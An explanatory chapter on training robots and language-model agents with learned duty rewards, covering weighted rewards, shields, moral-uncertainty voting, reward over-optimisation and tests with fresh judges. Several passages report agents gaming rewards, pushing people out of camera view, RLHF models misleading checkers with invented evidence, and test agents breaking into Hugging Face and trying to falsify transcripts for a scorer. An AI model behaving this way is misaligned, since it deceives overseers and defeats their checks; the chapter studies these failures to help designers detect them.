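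The required weight also changes if delivering does not end the episode. If the robot can deliver first and still complete the rescue after ten steps, delivering first returns 0.9 + 0.35w, and an immediate rescue is better only if w exceeds about 8.7. The method would require that weight even if the person were in no danger, because a later rescue has a lower discounted value and so counts as less ethical.

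### The weighted agent and the rule-guided agent

Dargasz applied the method to the bridge world, with −1 for a push and +1 for a rescue. The required weight was 0.53 for an agent that always starts from the same position. It rose to 3.56 over all possible states because in one of them, much like the state in the invented case, the agent has almost delivered the package and must turn back.

Dargasz then trained an agent for 30,000 episodes with a weight of 3.45, slightly below the value needed for the guarantee to hold in every state. The table compares this agent's 1,000 test episodes with those of the agent from the first experiments, which followed ranked rules learned from a judge's corrections.

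| | Weighted agent | Rule-guided agent |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with somebody in the water | 874 | 631 |
| Episodes with a completed rescue | 874 | 631 |
| Pushes | 0 | 44 |

The agents' rescue totals are not comparable, although the weighted agent looks better on every line where the two differ. Each agent rescued somebody in every episode in which a person ended up in the water. On this map, a person walking along the shore always fell in at the same spot. The weighted agent had learned this, so it went to the spot and waited for the fall before delivering its package. The rule-guided agent had no duty to rescue until somebody was in the water. It often delivered first, which ended the episode, so its figures leave out anyone who would have fallen in later. Whether that person would drown in a real town depends on where the robot goes after a delivery,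 which the simulation does not cover.

Waiting where a fall is predictable might be admirable, as it is in a lifeguard. But the weighted agent is rewarded for rescues, so it would gain nothing by warning the person or blocking the path. The behaviour also relies on the person always falling in the same place.

The pushes reflect what each agent had learned about timing. In its 44 conflicts of duties, the rule-guided agent followed its judge's ranking and rushed to the rescue, while the weighted agent had learned to wait a step for the bridge to clear. In a rescue that takes five steps, the weighted agent loses about 0.06w by waiting one step, compared with 0.9w by pushing.

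If the delay had been fatal, the weighted agent would probably still have waited, because it would have lost 0.59w for missing the rescue but 0.9w for the push. The rule-guided agent would have gone ahead. On this map the weighted agent could avoid the dilemma by waiting, so the comparison doesn't show that weights handle dilemmas better than rules.

The rule-guided agent is easier to repair. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot on another map, the agent kept heading for the old one and completed a rescue in only 99 of the 396 episodes in which somebody fell in. Retraining only the rescue network fixed this, whereas the weighted agent would have needed a new weight and complete retraining. Dargasz's method for calculating the weight requires a deterministic environment and a list of its states. There were too many states to list by hand, so a program estimated the list by random sampling.

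The rule-guided agent's ranking also shows why it pushed somebody. The only explanation for the weighted agent's conduct is that it maximised its reward, an explanation Knoks and Slavkovik call uninformative.

Both agents put duty ahead of the task even where that seems excessive. Like the rule-guided agent, a weighted agent went straight to the person who was stuck in the water but in no danger. When Dargasz placed a weighted agent beside its destination, the agent walked around the destination, because a delivery would have ended the episode before it could earn the reward for the rescue. Dargasz attributes this to the training set-up and recommends that designers avoid penalising an agent for completing its task first.

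### Training with the shield on

A shield only filters an agent's actions, and adding one after training can stop the agent from completing its task. Dargasz tested this on a map with two bridges, where a person stood permanently on one of them. One agent learned its delivery route without a shield, and the shortest route crossed the occupied bridge. When the shield was turned on, the agent pushed nobody, but it kept trying to enter the occupied bridge and delivered no packages in 1,000 episodes. A second agent, trained with the shield on, took the other bridge and delivered the package every time, also without pushing anyone.

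An invented example shows how the first agent could get stuck. Suppose the occupied bridge leads to the destination in five steps and the free one in nine. The agent learned its estimates when nothing stopped it from crossing, so its estimate for standing still includes a delay of only one step. Delivering after six steps is worth 0.53, while walking to the free bridge is worth only 0.39. When the shield blocks its first choice, the agent therefore stands still, and it faces the same choice on the next step. If the shield is on during training, the estimate for standing still falls, because waiting there does not lead to a delivery.

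A shield also depends on accurate predictions. Dargasz moved the standing person to the other bridge without retraining the shield's network, which predicts pushes. The agent continued to use that bridge and pushed the person off in 438 of 1,000 episodes, without ever detecting a conflict between its duties. Retraining only the shield's network stopped the pushes, but the agent then delivered only 586 of 1,000 packages, because its old route was blocked and it often wandered into the water. After Dargasz retrained the delivery network too, the agent delivered every package and pushed nobody.

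The shield formula guarantees compliance only if Safe(s) is correct. When a network estimates that set, the designer needs to test the shield in places the network has not seen, as with any other learned part of the robot. In the Jiminy Cricket games, where a classifier's verdicts acted as a kind of shield, most of the remaining harm came from wrong verdicts.

### Rewards for language-model agents

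Language models can now act as agents, and they too can face a conflict between duty and gain. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested this in two repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common pot. The models often failed to act on the moral side of the game even when the description made it explicit, particularly when doing so lowered their payoff.

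In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant and colleagues used reinforcement learning to change how language models behave. One of their rewards penalises a model for defecting against a player who has just cooperated, so the state has to record the other player's last move.

If this penalty is the only reward, the model gains nothing by breaking the rule. Once the designer adds the game's own payoffs, they must again choose how heavily to weight the penalty. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. If the other player cooperated last time and will do so again, and the model ignores later rounds, defecting still gives the higher total reward when the penalty is below 2. The rule may also permit more than people would. If the other player defected last time but is cooperating now, the model can exploit that player without penalty.

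An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, acknowledge that the trained models carried their behaviour over to similar games, but doubt that this shows the models had learned a general principle. Instead of games, they used written dilemmas, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent to die. They started from 680 cases, each with two possible actions, on which human annotators had disagreed. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned through every case from utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical standpoints, and its choices became the labels.

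An and Du trained a separate copy of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for each of the three theories. At each step the model wrote four answers to a case, and training reinforced the ones with higher rewards. An answer received 3 for the action the theory favoured, −1 for the other action and −3 if its decision was unclear. It also received 0.3 for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to a total of 2.

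An and Du tested the models on 50 new cases without mentioning any ethical theory in the instructions. The deontological score rose from 0.207 to 0.657, and the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964. The virtue-ethics score started at 0.586 and did not improve. An and Du suggest that the model's existing leaning towards virtue ethics made further training ineffective, but a score of 0.586 leaves plenty of room for improvement, so this is at best part of the explanation.

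An and Du measured how well the model's choices matched each theory, then converted the three results into shares that add up to 1. The scores are therefore not percentages of correct decisions, and one theory's score can rise because another's has fallen. The deontological score of 0.657 was the highest during training. It came halfway through, at step 75, and the score declined afterwards. Choosing the best point by its result on the 50 test cases makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would on new cases.

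The keyword reward is a further weakness. An and Du capped it so that the wrong action, which earns at most 1, can never earn more than the right one, which earns at least 3. But if all four answers choose the same action, their rewards can differ only because of their keywords, so the training then teaches the model only to use the vocabulary of duty.

Tennant and colleagues based their reward on a rule they had chosen, and An and Du based theirs on how another language model applied a theory. Neither project learned its reward from people's verdicts on what the agent did. The results therefore show that training can move a language model towards a given standard, but not that people would judge that its conduct fulfils a duty. A designer could keep An and Du's training method and replace the labels with people's verdicts, but the model would still be answering questions about conduct, not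 acting.

### Uncertainty between moral views

So far the designer has known which duty reward to use. If the judges or the designer are torn between moral views, training has to combine several moral rewards before weighing them against the task reward. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give each view a credence, a probability that it is correct. The designer can set the credences directly or take them from a survey of the people affected.

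The obvious method, multiplying each view's reward by its credence and adding the results, works only if the rewards share a scale. If one view counts a death as −1 and another counts a broken promise as −1,000, the second view dominates even at a low credence. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarian and deontological rewards have a common scale. They propose that a view's influence should depend on its credence, not on the size of its rewards, and test two voting methods based on this principle.

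In Nash voting, a separate learner represents each view and has a fixed budget of votes for the episode. At each step it spends votes for or against the available actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest total after weighting by credence. In variance voting, the learners cannot vote tactically. The program computes the votes from each view's estimated returns, and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

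sum over views i of Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

where Cᵢ is the credence, μᵢ(s) is the view's average estimate over the available actions, and σᵢ measures how widely its estimates typically spread.

Ecoffet and Lehman tried both methods on small simulated versions of the trolley problem. In one, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it hit X people. They assigned these values by hand:

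| View | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is neither learner's first choice, but it is a reasonable compromise if X is large. Nash voting almost never chose it, because the learner with the higher credence, however slight its lead, put its whole voting budget on its preferred action and won. Variance voting did choose to divert. If X is 10, both credences are 50 per cent and this is the only decision, the vote totals are about −0.27 for pushing, 0.49 for diverting and −0.21 for doing nothing.

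Variance voting has a different flaw, which is that adding an action neither moral view would ever favour can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent can only divert the trolley towards one person or let it hit ten, and the utilitarian view has a credence of 60 per cent. The agent diverts it. Now add a "doomsday" action worth −300 under the utilitarian view and −10 under the deontological view. This widens the spread of the utilitarian estimates so much that the difference between one death and ten almost disappears. With the values that Ecoffet and Lehman used, the agent now does nothing and ten people are hit. Nash voting did not have this problem in their test. Removing the doomsday action in advance would solve this case, but they see no obvious way to do the same in more complicated cases.

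The main consequence for duties is that no prohibition remains absolute. Once the spreads have settled, variance voting is equivalent to a weighted sum in which each view has the weight Cᵢ/σᵢ. The view that the robot must never push anyone therefore has a finite weight, so other views can outvote it. That may be right if the designer is unsure whether the prohibition is absolute. If the judges agree that it is, the designer can enforce it with a shield and use the vote to choose among the remaining actions.

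## How the trained agent comes to differ from its judges

Training reinforces whatever conduct scores well, but the judges approved only the conduct they saw. The agent may therefore come to act in ways they would not approve, even if their verdicts were careful and the duty has enough weight. Some conduct may score well only because of errors in the reward model. The agent may also meet situations that nobody judged, or act where the judges can't see it. If it explains what it does, training may improve the explanations without improving the conduct.

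### Search finds the reward model's errors

Suppose a reward model fails to flag 5 per cent of wrongful acts. A test on randomly chosen wrongful acts would find that it catches 95 per cent of them, which sounds good. But training doesn't pick acts at random. If the agent has fifty wrongful ways to save time and the model's errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes unflagged is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

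Training then steers the agent towards that act, because it saves time and carries no penalty. Fifty options is a small number, since the robot in the bridge world has six possible actions at each step, which makes about 60 million sequences of ten actions. Even with only fifty wrongful options, the model would have to miss no more than about 1 wrongful act in 1,000 to keep the chance of missing at least one of them to 5 per cent.

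In practice, errors are rarely independent. A model may miss one whole kind of act, such as pushing from behind, so that either all fifty options go unflagged or none do. The chance of a gap could then be as low as 5 per cent, but an agent that found the gap could use it everywhere. Nobody could spot the gap in advance by reading the learned reward function, whereas a reader could see that a hand-written reward makes it worthwhile to push people in and then rescue them.

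Researchers call this over-optimisation. Measuring it takes far more verdicts than people can easily supply, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of replies written by a language model. They then selected replies that a small model scored highly, or trained a language model to produce them, and had the large model score the results. As they optimised harder, the large model's scores rose at first and later fell, while the small model's scores kept rising.

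One of their methods was best-of-n, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured the strength of optimisation by the KL divergence, which grows as the new policy's choices move away from those of the original policy. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the large model's score followed the curve

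R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α reflects the early gains and β the damage from over-optimisation. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, d(α − β log d), which loses all its gains at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

Luck explains part of the gap between the two scores. If a score is the true value plus a random error, the conduct with the highest score will usually have a favourable error. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, and the errors have a quarter of the variance of the true values, conduct that scores 5 points above average is on average only 4 points better. But this kind of luck cannot make the conduct worse, because a higher score still means a higher expected value. The falling curves must therefore have another cause as well, perhaps larger errors on unusual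 replies.

A designer can recognise over-optimisation when the learned reward keeps rising but new verdicts on the latest runs level off or get worse. The simplest remedy is to return to an earlier version of the agent and train it no further. More comparisons and larger reward models also helped in these experiments, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

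Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Let M be the number of comparisons, p the share of judged replies that are relevant to a given request, K the permitted KL divergence, and σ the standard deviation of the true scores. They prove that the average gain is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

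M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of that many random draws is only a little better than the best of far fewer. With p at 0.01, 10,000 comparisons put the ceiling on the agent's gain at about 3.3σ, and allowing a K above 5.3 does not raise it. A million comparisons raise it only to about 4.5σ. The agent may well gain less than the ceiling in either case.

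Their experiments fit this pattern. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the judge. They trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and picked the best of up to 8,192 replies. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best true score, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. A curve in log M did almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns.

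The proof may be too pessimistic for a robot. It assumes that a verdict on one reply gives no information about the value of another, whereas a reward built on good features, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian, still applies on a different bridge. However, these studies measure average quality, and a robot that improves on average can still learn the one kind of push that its reward model fails to penalise. Both studies also used a model as the judge, and the replies had nothing to do with duties.

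### Situations the judges never saw

A reward model is least reliable for kinds of behaviour that are missing from its data, and training leads the agent towards such behaviour. The usual remedy is to keep collecting human judgements of the agent's latest behaviour and refitting the reward model to them.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated refitting of the reward model, again with a large reward model as the judge. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of a small language model's current replies to 1,000 instructions, refitted the reward model and trained the language model again. After the first round, the judge's scores fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After the fourth, the scores stayed positive at high divergence, and the gap between the learned reward and the judge had narrowed. Most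 methods gained little after the third round, and a small gap remained in every training setup they tried.

The best results came from keeping the comparisons from every round and restarting each time from the original policy. When training continued from the previous round's policy instead, the language model never recovered from its earlier over-optimisation, and its average score did not rise above zero in the last two rounds. This suggests that if the robot learns to exploit a gap in its reward, the designer should fix the reward and then retrain the robot from the start.

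This is good evidence that repeated judging can keep the average gap small. But Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole spread of scores, and by that measure the reward model and the judge diverged again when the policy moved far from its starting point. This matters for a prohibition because a push in one run out of 1,000 hardly changes the average.

New verdicts also cover only what happens during training. The reward model will still score a scene that nobody foresaw, such as the man under the fallen tree, and nothing about the score will show that it is a guess. A designer can fit several reward models from different starting points or different samples of the verdicts. The models should agree on familiar scenes and are more likely to differ on strange ones, so disagreement may be a sign that the scores are guesses.

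Using such a group of models, called an ensemble, can also make errors harder to exploit, and Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) recommend it in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Suppose three models each miss 5 per cent of wrongful acts, and the robot treats an act as forbidden if any of them flags it. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same act about once in 8,000, and the chance that at least one of fifty wrongful options goes unflagged falls from 92 per cent with one model to 0.6 per cent with three. But models fitted to the same verdicts tend to share their errors. If all three miss the same 2 wrongful acts in every 100, the chance is about 64 per cent. An ensemble also raises more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless acts, again independently, the three together flag 27 per cent.

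Wolf and colleagues report mixed results for ensembles. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the models from all rounds was not much better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, both averaging and using the lowest score improved substantially, and by the fourth round both came close to pooling all the comparisons.

When the models' predictions disagree, the robot needs a default. Stopping to ask for help is sensible when the robot is deciding whether to go onto a bridge, since waiting only delays a parcel, but it is a bad default if somebody may be drowning. The designer could program the robot to hold back when the predictions disagree about a prohibition but to start towards the person when they disagree about a rescue.

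### Conduct the judges cannot see

More verdicts do not help if the judges sincerely approve of something because they can't see what is wrong with it. Suppose a robot can cross by a main bridge, which a camera covers, or by a nearby footbridge, which the camera misses. Judges give a penalty of 2 for pushing a pedestrian on the main bridge, but they approve of the footbridge runs. Waiting for a pedestrian to clear either bridge lowers the reward by 0.6, and the detour to the footbridge lowers it by 0.3. The policy with the highest reward is then to take the footbridge whenever somebody is on the main bridge, and to push aside anyone in the way there. On camera, the robot appears to be giving way. Raising the penalty to 20 does not change this policy, because the robot never pushes anyone on the main bridge.

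This can happen without the robot intending to deceive anyone, because training finds the conduct that scores best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Foote, Russell, Dragan and others) proves that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail when people see only part of what happens.

Evidence that this happens with human judges is weaker than it first appeared. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. They then hired people to check the work, with a limit of 3 minutes for an answer and 10 for a program. RLHF raised the share of work that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved its correctness. People also approved wrong work more often:

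| Task | Wrong work approved before RLHF (%) | After RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Questions, reward from judgements of this task | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programs | 29.6 | 47.9 |

After RLHF, the models backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that people wrote. People made more mistakes when checking the trained models' programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them.

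A later re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), found serious problems in the code. In the question task, the reward model was never given the story, and the language model was given only a short opening passage, which in 86 to 88 per cent of cases contained too little information to answer the question. So the reward could only favour arguments that sounded right, whether or not the answers were correct. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information by design, but they did not mention this in their paper.

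The re-examination repeated one of the three settings with the full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When the stories were cut short again but the newer model was kept, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as reward rose, as it had originally, so the missing text cannot fully explain the original result. The re-examination did not repeat the human study or the other two settings.

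The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which the reward model can usually check more. It still shows what can go wrong when the reward depends on an account of the facts rather than the facts themselves. The ICLR Blogposts team accept this general danger, and say that commercial systems have already learned to mislead people when companies trained them on users' reactions.

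A designer can check for this problem by giving some judges the full record and others the usual view. If approval rises only among those with the usual view, the robot is getting better at looking dutiful. The designer can then give all the judges the full record. This is easy in a simulator, where the program records exactly who went into the water and when, but a real town will always have places without cameras. A full record may also be too long for judges to read carefully in the time they have.

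An agent may also be able to interfere with the record. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and looked for ways to falsify them. Greenblatt (2026), a co-investigator, adds in a summary that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Although the scorer was not a learned moral reward, a robot that can alter its own log could defeat one in the same way, so the designer should store the log where the robot cannot write to it.

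### Moral reasons without moral conduct

Language-model agents often explain themselves before they act, and a grader may score the explanation along with the action. Suppose a grader awards up to 2 points for a well-reasoned explanation and 1 point for waiting at the bridge, while waiting reduces the task reward by 1.2. An agent that explains its duty perfectly and then waits gets 2 + 1 − 1.2 = 1.8, while one that explains it equally well but crosses gets 2. Training therefore produces an agent that explains its duty well but doesn't wait. The keyword reward that An and Du used carries a similar risk.

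*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) tested whether agents trained on rewards for moral reasoning keep behaving well under pressure. The study trained three language models, with 8, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some versions learned only from the game's payoffs. Others also received a reward for moral actions, based on the work of Tennant and colleagues, or a reward for moral reasoning. To set the reasoning reward, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each explanation from 0 to 4, partly on whether it supported the chosen action.

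Singh then gave the agents short stories with four possible actions, each action scored from 0 to 1 for harms such as deception and selfishness. A lower average score means a more ethical choice. In the hostile tests, the agent received inserted instructions to take on one of five personas that dismiss ordinary morality. The main experiment used the largest model, 205 stories and five repetitions. In all but one training condition, a quarter of the episodes also included a hostile persona.

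| Training | Score without a persona | Average increase under hostile personas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Random reward, personas included | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Random reward, no personas | 0.058 | 0.177 |
| Reward for moral actions | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Reward for moral reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 |

Both moral rewards made the agent much harder to corrupt. The agent with a random reward also saw the personas but hardly improved, so exposure to them was not enough. The reward for reasoning did slightly better than the reward for actions, though one would expect it to do worse if it had taught the agent only to talk well.

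The protection was incomplete. When the persona was a named fictional schemer, the score of the agent trained on moral reasoning rose from 0.045 to 0.167, though the untrained agent's reached 0.280. In an earlier comparison without personas in training, the 9-billion-parameter model had no protection against this persona. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model suggested some protection but were too uncertain to be strong evidence.

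Singh concludes that an even smaller model, with 2 billion parameters and included for reference, learned to state ethical reasons without acting on them. The grader gave the model's explanations almost identical scores, and the model's choices worsened by 0.057 under hostile personas, compared with 0.037 for a version rewarded for moral actions. Singh's conclusion is possible, but a nearly constant reward would do little to change the model's wording either. The difference of 0.020 is also smaller than the margins of error that Singh reports for the larger models.

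In the first experiment, moral training also lowered the largest model's accuracy on 200 written moral questions from ETHICS, from 78.0 to 66.5 per cent. A designer who tested only these verdicts would have concluded that the training had failed, even though the agent made better choices in the stories.

Singh acknowledges that nobody checked the grader against human moral judgements, and that the agent may have drifted towards the grader's moral views. A single research group produced the scores for the stories and did not measure how well its annotators agreed. The study therefore shows that the training made the agent's choices more stable by the researchers' standard, but not that people would judge those choices to fulfil a duty, or that the agent would behave the same way outside the stories.

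A designer can fairly easily spot a mismatch between an agent's reasons and its actions by scoring them separately. Two signs are a growing number of runs in which the agent states a duty and then breaches it, and verdicts that change when the grader no longer sees the explanation. The obvious remedy is to hide the explanation from the grader and reward only the conduct. This also keeps the explanations useful as evidence. Singh cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training pressure on a model's written reasoning taught the model to hide its reward hacking rather than stop it. The drawback of rewarding only conduct is that conduct alone may not reveal a bad reason. For example, a robot that waits at the bridge only because it has noticed the camera looks the same as one that would wait anywhere.

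### Departures the judges would accept

The trained agent can also be right where a judge's answer was wrong. If a judge gives their usual answer to hard cases 85 per cent of the time, a reward fitted to many such answers may predict that usual answer more reliably than the judge gives it. In one set of experiments, Aouad and colleagues added noise so that 33.6 per cent of the labels contradicted the judge's true preference. Reward models trained on these labels still picked replies that scored better on the true standard, and they improved with more data in much the same way. An agent trained on such a reward will disagree with many individual answers but be closer to what the judge meant. This works only when the errors are random, because a bias that all the judges share does not average out.

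The agent may also find a better way to fulfil a duty than the judges had in mind, as Dargasz's weighted agent did when it waited a step for the bridge to clear. Whether a departure from the judgements is acceptable often depends on facts the judges did not have. Suppose one person is in the water 2 steps west of the robot, and another, who fell in earlier, is 6 steps east. If the robot goes to the nearer person first, it reaches them after 2 steps and the other after 10. If it follows the judge's order and goes first to the person who fell in earlier, it reaches them after 6 steps and the other after 14. When both can stay afloat for 12 steps, going to the nearer person first saves both, while the judge's order saves only one. When the person in the east has only 8 steps left and the other has plenty of time, only the judge's order saves both.

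A fair test is to show the judges both runs with the survival times and ask again. They should see the recordings but not the robot's justification, because a persuasive one could win their approval for the wrong reason. If they still object, the designer should treat the departure as an error in the reward, unless there is independent reason to think the judges are mistaken.

If the judges change their minds, the designer also has to decide what to do with their old answers. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping every comparison, but their simulated judge's standard never changed. People who now accept the nearest-first rescue may have rejected it a hundred times, and a reward refitted to all their answers would teach the robot the slower order again.

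## Testing whether judges accept the agent's conduct

After a few rounds of judging, refitting and retraining, the designer has to decide whether the robot is ready. A high score under the learned reward does not show that it is, because the score may be due to errors in the reward. The designer can test the finished robot directly by recording what it does, showing the recordings to people who supplied none of the training data, and asking them whether it fulfilled its duty.

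### Fresh judges

Checking the learned reward against the judgements already on file would take less work, but a good match would be weak evidence because the program chose the reward to match those judgements. Holding some of them back from the fitting helps with that problem only. They still describe runs by earlier versions of the robot, which may not show its latest habits. The judges may also have changed, since somebody who has watched the robot improve for weeks may no longer notice that it crowds pedestrians.

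Fresh judges should come from the same groups as the first ones and see the full record of each run, but not the robot's explanation of it. Asking them what the robot was permitted or required to do, rather than how moral its conduct was, should keep out some general distrust of machines. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports an experiment in which people rated the same conduct as less moral when an AI was responsible (53.1 on average, against 61.7 for a human), but showed no clear difference when they judged whether it was permissible or wrong. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* cites evidence that people are warmer and more forgiving towards cute AI avatars, so the recordings should show either a plain marker or the robot that people will actually meet.

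The designer should also include staged breaches, such as obvious pushes, without telling the judges. If the judges catch 27 of 30, they probably miss about a tenth of real breaches, and more if those are subtler.

### How many runs to show

If the robot breaches its duty in a share p of its runs, the chance that n random runs contain no breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest breach rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

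p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 random episodes contain no breach, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the breach rate is below about 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without a breach. If one breach turns up in the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent. Even a 1 per cent rate may be too high, since a robot that makes 200 deliveries a day could commit two breaches a day.

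The judges' mistakes complicate this test. If they wrongly object to 1 acceptable run in 100, a faultless robot would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without an objection. One solution is to send every run that draws an objection to five more judges and count it as a breach if most of them also object. The designer has to set this rule before the test, or they will be tempted to keep asking more judges until the objection is overruled.

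Random episodes also contain few conflicts of duties, which are the hard cases. In the bridge world, only 44 of 1,000 episodes had one, so 300 random episodes would include about 13. Finding no breaches in 13 conflicts is compatible with a true breach rate of one in five. Collecting 300 conflicts at random would take about 6,800 episodes, so it makes sense to stage them and report the result separately.

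Dargasz staged conflicts by starting each of 1,000 runs in the same state. That works for estimating how chance affects the results, but it tests only one situation. If nothing in the world is random and the agent always takes its highest-valued action, every such run will be identical. The designer needs to vary where people stand, how they move and how long the swimmer can last. The judges should assess whether the agent made an acceptable choice in each conflict, because every option may breach a duty.

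The bound holds only for the kind of world the designer sampled. On one map, the weighted agent that Dargasz trained completed 877 rescues in the 877 episodes in which somebody ended up in the water. When the dangerous spot moved from the shore to a bridge, it completed 61 rescues in 791 such episodes. The agent would have passed any test of this kind that used only the first map.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

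A robot that stops for ten steps at every bridge, whether or not anyone is on it, will rarely push anybody. Judges may accept nearly all of its runs, even though it isn't responding to people. The designer can detect this with matched pairs, by staging the same scene twice with one morally relevant fact changed and checking whether the robot's conduct changes too.

Suppose one person is blocking the bridge and another is in the water. In one version the swimmer is calm and can last another minute, and in the other he is going under. Judges may well want the robot to wait in the first version and go in the second. An agent with a fixed ranking, like the one in the first bridge-world experiments, goes in both versions. It is right half the time if each run is scored separately, but it scores zero if a pair counts only when both versions are right.

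Other pairs change something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the swimmer's coat or whether a camera covers the bridge, and the robot should act the same way in both cases. For a language model choosing from a list, the designer can swap the order of the options. In the test cases An and Du used for their moral training, the first of the two actions fits the deontological label 74.7 per cent of the time, so a model that always picked the first action would match the label that often without having learned anything about duty.

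The judges, not the designer, should determine which facts matter. Each judge should ideally see only one version, because people who see both may adjust their second answer to look consistent.

### Comparing the robot with the judges

Fresh judges will not accept every run, since they would not accept every choice a fellow judge made. To find a fair target, the designer can ask some judges what the robot should do in each scene, play their answers out in the simulator, and mix those runs with the robot's own. Other judges then rate the runs without knowing which are the robot's. Suppose they rate 300 runs of each kind, and accept 88 per cent of those chosen by judges and 86 per cent of the robot's. The 2-point difference is within the margin of error of about 5 points, so the robot looks no worse than a judge. If they accepted only 70 per cent of the robot's runs, it would clearly look worse.

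The designer also has to know how far the judges agree with one another, and here the raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two judges each object to 5 per cent of runs. If they picked those runs at random, they would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 per cent, of all runs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two judges each object to five runs in every 100 and agree on 93 of them, kappa is only about 0.26. They object to just one or two of the same runs. This leaves no clear standard for the robot to meet, so the wording of the duty probably needs revising before any change to the robot.

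### Moral Turing tests

In Alan Turing's test, a computer passes if people cannot tell its answers from a human's. In 2000, Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version, in which the answers concern right and wrong. A machine might fail this version by answering better than people do, so they also proposed a comparative version, in which judges pick the more moral answers. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

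Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions of the test on 286 American adults. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages about why some act was or was not wrong. In each pair, a student had written one passage and the language model GPT-4 the other. GPT-4 passed the comparative version. Before participants knew that a computer had written any of the passages, they preferred GPT-4's on seven of ten qualities, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness, even though the researchers had chosen the best answers from 68 students. GPT-4 failed the original version because participants, once told that a computer had written one passage in each pair, identified it more often than chance in nine of the ten pairs.

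The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports a similar result from a study in which 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for The New York Times, but saw no clear difference in nuance.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found no such general preference. It tested two older models from the GPT-3.5 family, and people told the models' answers from human ones 64 and 71 per cent of the time. People did prefer the newer model's answers to human ones on dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. But they agreed less with any answer they believed came from a machine, whether or not it did. Comparative tests therefore need to hide the source of each answer well.

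The main objection to these tests is that they reward persuasive writing. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to the GPT-4 experiment, attributes the ratings to style, as its title indicates. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* adds that emotional language and displays of confidence make people see a model as more human-like, particularly when it gives moral advice. Aharoni and colleagues concede that style and content are hard to separate, and suggest that later studies could replace the prose with something like illustrations. Recordings of a robot would also leave little room for style to sway judges, and they would show conduct, which none of these studies tested.

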